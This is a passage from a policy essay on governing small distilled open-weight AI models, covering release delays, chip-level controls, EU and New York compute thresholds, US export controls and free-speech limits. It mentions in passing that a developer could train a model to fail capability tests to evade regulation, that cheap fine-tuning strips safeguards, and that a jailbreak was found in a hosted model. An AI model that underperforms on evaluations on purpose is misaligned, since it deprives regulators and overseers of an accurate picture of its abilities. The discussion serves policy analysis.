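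|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier model | April 2026 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Large open-weight model | November 2026 | 7 | 48% | 87% |
| Phone-sized open-weight model | April 2027 | 12 | 28% | 78% |
| The same phone model, six months late | October 2027 | 18 | 15% | 70% |

Only the first date is real. The step to a model that runs on a phone is a guess, although an eight-month gap has a precedent. On science questions, DeepSeek's large R1 model passed o1-mini's score after four months, and a distilled model small enough to run on a phone matched that score after eight. Carrying out a cyber attack is much harder than answering exam questions, so the same steps could take longer.

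With fast patching, the six-month delay cuts the share of vulnerable systems from 28% to 15%. This benefits only systems whose attackers would use a phone-sized model. The delay does not stop a criminal who can rent a server from using the large open-weight model from November 2026 onwards.

The delay also works only until someone else publishes an equivalent. Let $d$ be the planned delay, $t_S$ the date on which the developer would otherwise have released the small model, and $t_E$ the later date on which an equivalent of the same size appears elsewhere. Then

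$$\text{months gained} = \min(d,\; t_E - t_S)$$

If a foreign company published a similar phone model in June 2027, the six-month delay would gain only two months, and 23% of systems would still be vulnerable. A rival is likely to release a small model sooner if a large open-weight one already exists, because others can distill or compress it, as PrismML did with Qwen. Delaying a small model therefore gains more time when its teacher is closed and no open model of any size is nearly as capable.

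Earlier warning helps defenders at every stage. If testers had foreseen the ability in January 2026 and defenders had started then, 35% of systems would have been vulnerable in November instead of 48%, and 21% in April 2027 instead of 28%. Once models with this ability run on phones, a three-month warning helps defenders less than a six-month delay. But the warning also protects them against attackers who use servers, and no rival can undo it by publishing a model.

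### Defences outside the model

The measures Toner suggests would work whether or not the attacker used AI. In cyber security, they include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into defensive software before attackers get similar ones, and planning how to recover from a large attack. She stresses that she is not an expert in cyber security or biology, and offers her suggestions as a sketch.

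Patching is probably the best use of a short buffer, because defenders can use the frontier model to look for flaws before attackers have anything like it. But someone then has to write a fix for each flaw, and every owner has to install it. A browser can update itself within days, while the owner of an old hospital scanner or factory controller may wait years for a safe moment to change its software. Attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw on machines that don't have it yet. In the table, the 10% column is closer to the browser's pace and the 2% column to the factory controller's.

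In biology, the most useful checks come between the design of an organism and its production. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. Pilz and colleagues note that this screening, along with controls on laboratory equipment, could stop someone from making a pathogen even if the necessary knowledge were widely available. This defence is well suited to small open-weight models because it doesn't depend on the model refusing harmful requests. But every supplier has to take part, because an attacker can order from one that doesn't screen.

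Toner also suggests stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. A government can stockpile masks within a year, but it can't predict how long a universal flu vaccine will take to invent. Toner thought the buffer for AI that can help novices make known pathogens had already begun by April 2025, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. Counting from then, more than a year and a half of the buffer had passed by the end of 2026.

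Fraud is the misuse for which small models are already good enough, so defenders have no time left to prepare before the capability spreads. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that managing AI misuse increasingly resembles cyber security or fraud prevention more than traditional nonproliferation. That seems right for fraud. A company that confirms every large transfer by calling a number it already has on file is much harder to defraud by email, even if a model writes the message well.

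### When preparation comes too late

Toner acknowledges that preparation fails if defences take longer to build than the capability takes to spread. She adds that someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already on people's computers much better at hacking. That would end the buffer without a new model release. She is also pessimistic about a world where several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval.

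A stronger model does not always help the defender. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a company whose protein predictor is better than the attacker's but still can't find a cure for the toxin the attacker designed. Their review of the problem finds other limits:

- The leaders' advantage is greatest against individuals and much smaller against states or large companies.
- It shrinks when extra performance stops being useful, though leaders could still run many more copies.
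- Some defences carry costs of their own, such as reading private messages to detect manipulation.

Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to restrict the spread of an ability that gives attackers a lasting advantage. They also want developers to give the weights of advanced models only to responsible researchers. The value of delaying such an ability depends largely on whether a defence is coming. If a small model would arrive in month 12 and the defence in month 15, delaying the model by at least three months would prevent the exposure entirely, provided nobody else released an equivalent. If no defence is coming, a six-month delay prevents six months of attacks, after which the danger begins as before.

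Interconnects considers the reaction to Mythos too broad. It recalls similar fears when OpenAI withheld GPT-2, and argues that opponents of open models respond to many separate unknowns with one simple policy, which could itself weaken cyber defences. The GPT-2 comparison is weak evidence, because a model that finds hundreds of flaws in a modern browser poses a threat that GPT-2 did not. The point about defences is stronger, because a hospital that can't send its code or network data to an outside company may need a capable model that runs on its own machines, and a ban on open-weight models would remove that option.

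### Safeguards in the chips

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes keeping weights open while controlling some of the hardware that runs them. He fears that restrictions alone push people towards smuggled chips, foreign services and unsupervised use. He has good evidence that people evade controls, since US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. He also cites a survey in which 69% of organizations knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI tools. This is less relevant because those tools were public services, so the result doesn't show what people do when a model's weights are unavailable.

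His main example is FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A chip would carry a second processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure, which would check how people use the chip and sign a record of it. The record could prove, for instance, that a training run stayed below a certain amount of computing, without revealing the model. Gomes wants to start with three rules:

1. Chips would sign a record of every training run above a set size.
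2. Models trained with roughly frontier-level computing would run only as approved copies on hardware that can prove what it is running.
3. The hardware would check in with an authority at regular intervals, and would lose some of its capabilities if it failed to do so.

Chips without a permanent connection could verify their licences offline and renew them from time to time. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would review the records and investigate suspicious patterns. Gomes doesn't take the nuclear model literally, because software is easy to copy and changes much faster than nuclear technology. He thinks weights resemble encryption software more than centrifuges, so he would put the controls in the chips.

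These rules fit large models much better than small ones. Gomes cites research in which ten harmful examples and less than $0.20 of training removed a model's safeguards, and he criticizes existing law for not covering such cheap changes. His own first rule wouldn't cover them either, because so little training would fall below its threshold. A small distilled model would also fall below the threshold in the second rule.

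Hardware controls would also miss chips already in use. Gomes points out that the world phased out ozone-destroying chemicals by changing new production first, and expects uncontrolled AI chips to become a smaller share of the total in the same way. That works for frontier training, which always needs the newest chips. It works less well against misuse of small models, since one old data-centre chip could probably supply enough computing for a fraud campaign, according to Puri. To control models on phones and laptops, governments would have to put the enclosure in every one, which is close to Toner's picture of inspectors checking everyone's soil. She doubts that firmware controls will stop terrorists, but thinks they might help verify agreements between the United States and China.

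Controls that reach so many machines would also be easy to abuse. A government could use them to shut down research or businesses it disliked. Gomes also cites Heim's 2024 warning that a remote off-switch could deter buyers even in allied countries. Gomes proposes that several parties authorize any shutdown, that each use be logged publicly, and that the rules expire unless governments renew them. He thinks getting chip makers to cooperate would be harder than the engineering.

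One technique he describes, the trusted execution environment, could matter for phones sooner. It is a protected part of a processor whose contents the device's owner can't read. In a system called DistilLock, a company's model runs inside one on the user's device, and the user can train a smaller model from it without seeing its weights. Most of these protected areas are in ordinary processors, which run models about 12 times more slowly than GPUs on average, so for now they suit small models best. In one test, DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student model produced about 26 tokens per second inside a trusted execution environment.

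A developer could use this approach to offer a model that works offline and keeps data private, without publishing the weights. It would suit people who only want to use the model, but not researchers who need to inspect or change the weights. The developer would still rely on the security of every device to keep the weights secret.

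## How laws count a small distilled model

A law that delays dangerous models or requires developers to test them must specify which models it covers. Legislators in Europe and the United States have mostly used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This is a poor guide to small distilled models, because a distilled model can gain much of the ability of the model it learns from with a fraction of the compute. New York passed a law in 2025 that explicitly covered some distilled models, then repealed the clause the following spring.

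### The sum for a 30-billion-parameter student

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a common estimate of training compute $C$ for a model that uses all its parameters on every token:

$$C \approx 6\,P\,D$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. For a student with 30 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives

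$$6 \times (30\times10^{9}) \times (15\times10^{12}) = 2.7\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | The student's compute | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | 10²³ | 27 times the threshold | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 27% of it | Risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity |
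| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 2.7% of it | Transparency and incident reports, plus a published safety framework from large companies |

The student would have to train on about 56 trillion tokens to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and on about 556 trillion to reach California's. A mixture-of-experts model such as gpt-oss-20b needs even less training compute for its size, because only the parameters active for each token count.

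The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for ability. But developers can estimate compute before training starts, while nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. Developers need the early estimate because they must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold. Compute doesn't track size closely either. In the guidelines' examples, a model with 600 million parameters exceeds the lowest threshold and one with 3.8 billion doesn't, because the smaller model was trained on eleven times as much text.

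Lowering the thresholds would help only a little. A threshold of 2 × 10²⁴ would catch the 30-billion-parameter student but miss a phone-sized one of 12 billion parameters trained on the same text. A threshold low enough to catch phone-sized models would also cover many harmless ones. Puri raises a similar objection to tighter limits on computing power.

### What Europe adds to the count

Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should generally count all the computing that contributed to a model's capabilities, but when they distill a model, they don't have to count the computing that trained the teacher. They must still count the computing the teacher uses to write training text, including text they later discard, unless that text is publicly accessible.

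The computation used to generate a teacher's text rarely adds much to the student's total. Generating the 800,000 samples that R1 produced for DeepSeek's small models would have taken less than 10²² operations, even if each sample had been as long as R1's answers to contest problems and R1 had used all its parameters on each token. If a teacher using 100 billion parameters per token generated all 15 trillion of the student's training tokens, at two operations per parameter, that would add 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The total would be 5.7 × 10²⁴, still below the systemic-risk threshold. The student would cross the threshold if the developer kept only one in ten of the teacher's answers, because discarded answers count too. But the developer could avoid this by publishing the synthetic text, since the Commission excludes public synthetic text on the grounds that it may be impossible to distinguish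 from other public data.

Under the guidelines, a developer who starts from existing weights must count the computing used to train them. A pruned model's total therefore includes all the computing that trained the large model, while the total for a student model that starts from random weights does not. As a result, two models of the same size and ability could fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

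What counts as a separate model is also somewhat unclear. The Commission treats everything a company does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's life, and mentions distillation and quantization in explaining why. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a law firm's commentary, takes the guidelines to mean that the computing used for the original model counts towards its smaller variants. This reading seems right for a quantized version from the same company, but it is harder to reconcile with the exception for teacher models when a student model has its own full training run. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

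A company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For the 30-billion-parameter student, a third would be 9 × 10²³ operations. PrismML's kind of compression and the twenty-cent retraining that removes safeguards would both probably use far less. If a company exceeds the threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the new version keeps the original's high-impact capabilities, according to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*.

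Publishing the weights reduces a developer's duties further. A model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from most of the documentation rules if its weights, architecture and instructions for use are public and the developer doesn't charge for it. An open release of the 30-billion-parameter student would therefore require a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, but no tests for cyber or biological misuse.

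Open models with systemic risk lose the exemption and have the same duties as closed ones. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Act's voluntary code of practice encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to recall a model, though a recall does not affect existing copies.

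### New York's distillation clause

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally defined a frontier model in two ways. The first definition covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. The second, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered any model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" that met the first definition, if the distilled model's computing cost more than $5 million. An earlier Senate print of the bill set no minimum cost for distilled models.

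The act applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. They had to publish a safety protocol and report incidents within 72 hours, and they could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths from a biological weapon. When testing a model, they also had to consider whether someone could use it to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk, so the developer of a teacher model had to account for distillation.

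The price of cloud computing determines whether the clause would have covered the 30-billion-parameter student. The Commission assumes in its guidelines that an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and runs at half that rate. Training the student would then take about 1.5 million chip-hours, which would exceed the $5 million threshold only at more than $3.30 an hour. A 12-billion-parameter student would exceed it only at more than $8 an hour. The law used average published prices at the start of training, so a fall in prices could have exempted a developer without making the model any safer.

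The wording left other gaps:

- Only the final training run counted towards the cost. A developer that began with an existing open model and briefly trained it on a frontier model's answers could have argued that the cost was a few thousand dollars.
- The teacher had to be a frontier model under the first definition, so a student of a student escaped.
- Distillation meant "supervised learning" that gave the small model "similar or equivalent capabilities". A developer could have said that its phone model was much weaker than the teacher, or that on-policy distillation, which grades the student's own text, is closer to reinforcement learning.
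- A start-up that distilled someone else's frontier model would rarely have spent $100 million, and so would have owed nothing.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature change it. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law, then negotiated a compromise with its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The distillation clause may have been dropped simply because California's law has no equivalent.

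The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed and replaced the original article. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendment, which Hochul signed on March 27, removed the distillation clause and copied California's definition almost word for word. The law firm Alston & Bird had given March 19 as the original act's effective date, so the clause may have been in effect for eight days. The clause was still absent on November 14, 2026, when Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* defined a frontier model only by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, effective January 1, 2027. The new article also drops the ban on releases that create an unreasonable risk.

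The new definition counts the original training run and any later "material modifications" together. A pruned version of a frontier model probably still qualifies, as in Europe, but a distilled student model with new weights does not.

One part of the new law would suit small models well if it applied to them. When developers assess catastrophic risk, they can disregard information that is already public in a similar form, but only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained general-purpose model). This is a marginal-risk test that uses the web, excluding the output of rival models, as its baseline. A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous advice by pointing to another open model that gives it. This avoids the problem of total risk growing through a series of models that each add only a little to the one before.

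### Tests by ability, derivation or developer

The EU AI Act already lets the Commission designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. But that standard rises as the frontier advances. If a phone-sized model matched Claude Mythos a year later, it might no longer count as advanced, although it could attack the same unpatched systems. A fixed level of dangerous ability, like OpenAI's High threshold, would address this problem better.

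A developer could evade an ability test by training its model to refuse or fail the test questions, knowing that users could undo this. The test would therefore have to include hostile retraining like OpenAI's on gpt-oss. An ability test would also flag useful models. A model that assists a vaccine researcher needs much of the biological knowledge that a weapons test measures, and a tool that finds flaws in a hospital's network can find them in someone else's. Testing every small model would cost too much for universities and start-ups. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others, and warned against judging them all under one label.

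A derivation test like New York's makes sense because having a frontier teacher is a good reason to suspect that a small model is unusually capable. The test is also easy to evade, since the weights carry no record of the teacher and a developer can put another model between the teacher and the small model. A broad version would cover a spam filter trained on a frontier model's labels. New York avoided this by requiring similar capabilities, but someone then has to measure them, which turns the derivation test into an ability test.

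Tests based on the developer are the easiest to check. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that American bills often combine a high compute threshold with a test of cost or revenue. The amended New York law puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, a bill from July 2026, has three tiers. According to *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, any developer that trains a model past 10²⁶ operations would have to provide transparency and incident reports. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need an annual independent audit. The top tier, for companies with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, adds continuing outside assessment and would cover roughly five companies.

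New York's law sorts companies by revenue, but its duties apply only to their frontier models. A rule could instead cover every model such a company publishes. That would include a small distilled model, but also harmless ones such as OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper. A company could evade the rule by licensing its model's outputs to an independent start-up and letting the start-up train and publish the distilled model.

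A combination of criteria would probably work better than any single one. A law could require companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to test every general-purpose open-weight model they publish, whatever its size, and to include hostile retraining in the tests. These companies already have the staff and the tests. Speech recognizers would be exempt because they are not general-purpose. Such a law would have required OpenAI to test gpt-oss-20b directly instead of relying on the results for the larger model.

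This would still miss companies like PrismML, which compress other people's models, and any foreign developer that stays below 10²⁶. A power to designate individual models, like the Commission's, could cover their models. But unless regulators hear about a model before its release, they will usually designate it after people have downloaded it.

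## Export controls on model weights

Export controls can stop a developer from sending a model abroad, even if the developer has met every duty to test and report. Cremean (2026) describes them as federal rules that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. Most civilian technology falls under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department has used these regulations to restrict AI models twice, but neither measure covered weights that anyone can download. In January 2025 it controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, and in June 2026 it restricted who could use two models that Anthropic hosted.

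### The 2025 rule and its exclusion for published weights

On January 13, 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it dealt with chips, but it also added model weights to the list of controlled technology, as entry 4E091. According to *The Parting Blow*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the entry covered the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, including any later training. Exporting these weights to any destination required a licence, which BIS would normally grant for Japan, the United Kingdom and 16 other allies and partners, and refuse for anywhere else.

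The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) justifies the controls by citing the harm that more capable models could do in the wrong hands, including through chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and mass surveillance. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), BIS did not think any existing model had reached the threshold but expected the most advanced ones to reach it soon.

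Open-weight models were exempt, however much computing had gone into them, because of a rule much older than AI. The Export Administration Regulations generally do not cover published technology, which means technology the public can get without restrictions on passing it on, for instance from a library, at an open conference or on a public website. Without this exclusion, a professor might need a licence before a foreign student could read her paper. According to Mondaq's commentary, an open model's licence terms can matter because weights that people may download but not share might not count as published.

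In 2024 the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications and internet policy, recommended that the government monitor the risks of open models and keep the option of restricting future ones. It did not recommend restricting the open models available at the time.

BIS extended the exclusion to closed models trained with less computing than the most advanced published model, so the threshold could rise. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model below that figure would have been exempt. This is a kind of marginal-risk test, though it uses training compute as a proxy for ability.

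The other extension covered models built on published weights. A company that trained an open model further and kept the result closed stayed exempt unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the computing used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. The kind of compression PrismML applied to Qwen would use far less computing than either limit.

A small distilled model would not have needed the exclusion. The 30-billion-parameter student in the earlier example takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train, under 3% of the threshold, so its developer could have sold the closed weights abroad without a licence under 4E091. But under the rule, quantizing a controlled model's weights did not change their status if they were produced abroad, and a quantized American model would presumably have stayed controlled as well.

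Because of the exclusion, a company with a model above the threshold could have put the file on a public website without a licence, but needed one to send it to a single Brazilian firm. BIS would probably have refused that licence. Gomes calls this the open-weight paradox, because the controls apply only to a narrow class of closed models and do not cover most open development. The gap had little effect at the time, since BIS knew of no model, open or closed, above the threshold, but it would have mattered much more once someone published one.

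On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI diffusion rule, BIS began to rescind it and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The text stayed in the regulations until November 19, 2026, when a new rule on chips formally removed it, including 4E091, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

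### The letters of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, and by Friday night nobody could use it. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher had found a jailbreak that might let people use the model for cyber attacks, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government about it. Anthropic replied that the same jailbreak affected models that had been on the market for months.

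On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a licence. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, discusses the letter on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*.

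The order also applied inside the United States, because sharing controlled technology with a foreigner there is a "deemed export", so it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. McGuire notes that the Biden administration generally left deemed exports out of its controls on emerging technology because of the effect on American business.

Reuters (2026) reports that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Lutnick had named a danger without giving evidence for it, and Bloomberg's reporters, who also saw the letter, found no explanation in it of why the restrictions were necessary.

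Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) describes the order as unprecedented. At a G7 summit lunch that month with Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, French president Emmanuel Macron warned that America's ability to "turn off the switch" overnight would hurt American AI companies and the economies that build on them. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* recounts the exchange.

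Members of Congress also had questions. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, from Rep. Liccardo's office and dated June 18, 2026, calls the action an apparently significant new use of export powers that matters to the whole American AI industry.

On June 26 Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which exempted a list of American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter gave no exemption for Fable 5. It also recorded Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards and releases for both models.

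Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He cited BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned on July 1 with additional safeguards. Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions, though no longer because of a licence requirement.

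Commerce restricted two products worldwide and gained a say in how their developer would release them. It did so without publishing a rule in the Federal Register or inviting public comment. This method appeals to officials who want to act quickly, but other developers can't predict when they might receive a similar letter.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Critics doubt that either provision covers the use of a hosted model. When someone in Paris asks Fable a question, the user and the server exchange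 text, but the weights stay on the server. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) likewise argues that Lutnick stretched laws on transferring technology to cover its use.

BIS's past advice supports the critics. It told cloud companies that "providing computational capacity would not be subject to" the regulations, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this guidance and adds that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote use of chips. Congress hasn't passed it. Chips and models are different, but if BIS thought it needed a new law to control remote use of chips, it is hard to see why it didn't need one for models.

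The government's reading has some merit. Anyone who can question a hosted model at length can train another model on the answers, so part of the model's ability can cross a border even if its weights don't. Some answers, such as working code to exploit an unknown flaw, may themselves be sensitive technology. These risks support controls on bulk collection and certain kinds of output, but they don't justify requiring a licence for ordinary foreign use, such as a Canadian asking for help with a spreadsheet. Anthropic complied and Lutnick withdrew the controls within three weeks, so it is still unsettled whether the government's reading is correct.

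The objection doesn't apply to a weights file. A developer that sends one to a customer abroad is exporting it in the ordinary sense, and 4E091 treated the transfer as an export. Weights are difficult to control because export rules exclude published technology.

| How a foreign person gets the model | January 2025 rule | Letter of June 12, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sends them the closed weights | Licence at 10²⁶ operations or more | Licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
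| They use the model on the developer's servers | No licence | Licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though the legal basis is doubtful |
| They download published weights | No licence | Not affected |

The military-intelligence provision covers only items subject to the Export Administration Regulations, and published technology is not, so Lutnick could not have used the provision to stop downloads of a model that was already public. He could have sent a letter while the weights were still private. A company that published them anyway might argue that publication had taken them outside the regulations, but few companies would risk criminal penalties to test that argument.

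Even with clear legal authority, the June order would have failed against an open-weight model. The letter came three days after Fable's release. In that time, thousands of people could have copied a small model's file, and Anthropic would have had no way to disable those copies.

The order may also have made open weights more attractive abroad. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that too much control can be as harmful as too little. A foreign bank that lost Fable overnight has good reason to want a model that a US order cannot disable, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

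### What controls can reach once weights are public

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work once a model's weights are public, if they apply at the right chokepoints, meaning places where people who want a capability must deal with someone the government can regulate. Khawam is right that the choice of chokepoint matters more than the strictness of the control, because even a strict licence requirement for passing on a file would be useless if the file were already on a million computers.

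The obvious time to control a model's weights is just before their public release, when the government would have one company to deal with and no copies to track down. But a licence to publish is a much broader measure than a licence to sell to one customer. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads them, and that such controls do little about domestic misuse. The second objection is especially strong for fraud, because a criminal in the United States can use a model without exporting it.

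A frontier model hosted by its developer is another chokepoint, because other companies may want to train their own models on its outputs. If the developer can keep foreign rivals from collecting those outputs, the rivals have to train their small models on the outputs of a weaker model. The June order would have had this effect, and would also have cut off every legitimate foreign customer. Narrower checks on accounts that send unusually large numbers of prompts would do less damage, but they can't undo training that has already happened.

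The government has most often chosen chips as the point of control. The rule of November 2026 requires a licence to export advanced chips to any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". For an AI chip, this measure is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that BIS now sees renting computing power as a way around its chip controls, much like shipping the chips to China.

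That limit restricts training a frontier model much more than training a small student. Running at half their peak speed, 760 H100s could train the 30-billion-parameter student from scratch in 83 days, and a 12-billion-parameter one on the same text in 33 days. A Chinese company could do this in a foreign data centre without putting the data centre over the limit. Retraining a published model, or removing its safeguards, takes far less computing. The rule may still help indirectly by making it harder to build the large foreign models from which others distill small ones.

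Once a phone-sized model's weights are public, none of these measures keeps the model from people who want it. To prevent access, a government would have to act before release, which raises a constitutional question in the United States.

### Bernstein and the right to publish code

American courts dealt with a similar question in the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon for export purposes. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a paper on Snuffle, an encryption method he had designed, along with its human-readable source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that the requirement violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

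During the case, responsibility for most encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department, whose regulations already excluded published technology. Commerce made encryption software an exception to that exclusion, so posting the code on the internet could count as an export. It could try a similar exception for model weights.

A district judge ruled for Bernstein, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed, two to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. It also found that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak, and that it gave officials too much discretion with too few safeguards. But the judges stressed that their ruling was narrow and did not treat all software as speech. The court soon withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case,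 and in January 2000 the government relaxed its encryption rules before the panel could do so. The withdrawn opinion does not bind later courts, but the Sixth Circuit held in 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, that the First Amendment protects source code.

This reasoning is harder to apply to weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If so, the government could restrict a student model's weights but would have much more trouble restricting a paper on how to distill such a model.

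Other lawyers disagree. An article in Lawfare, a website on national-security law, contends that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech", because developers make them out of human expression and they model expressive activity. The government would then have to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law, by showing that a restriction served a compelling purpose and was the least restrictive way to achieve it. The article concedes that its premise is contestable. The premise seems too broad, since a spam filter also learns from human writing, and few people would consider its weights an expressive work.

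A better argument for protection is that researchers publish weights so that others can examine them. Researchers need the weights themselves to study how a model stores facts or to test a claim about tamper resistance. Publishing the weights therefore communicates something to these researchers, even if most people who download them only want to run the model.

Even if model weights receive some protection as speech, restrictions on publishing them could still be upheld. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from posting it. The court applied a less demanding test because the order targeted what the program did. A rule against publishing models that can attack hospital networks would probably get similar treatment, but a rule against publishing models that express certain political views would not.

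### A licence with protections for speech

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, and proposes that any system for licensing them include First Amendment protections regardless. This is sensible, because a government could then act before the courts decide the question, and the courts would be less likely to strike down the whole system.

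Earlier cases show what such protections can involve. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide within a short, fixed time. To keep a film off the screen, the censor also had to go to court and prove that the law did not protect it. Courts require fewer safeguards for permits unrelated to content, such as those for using a public park, but officials must still follow clear standards that a judge can review.

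A licensing system for weights could publish a threshold for dangerous capabilities, test the model after hostile retraining, and give officials perhaps 60 days to decide and give written reasons. The June order would have met almost none of these standards. It applied "until further notice", and Lutnick did not say publicly what Anthropic had to prove to get a licence.

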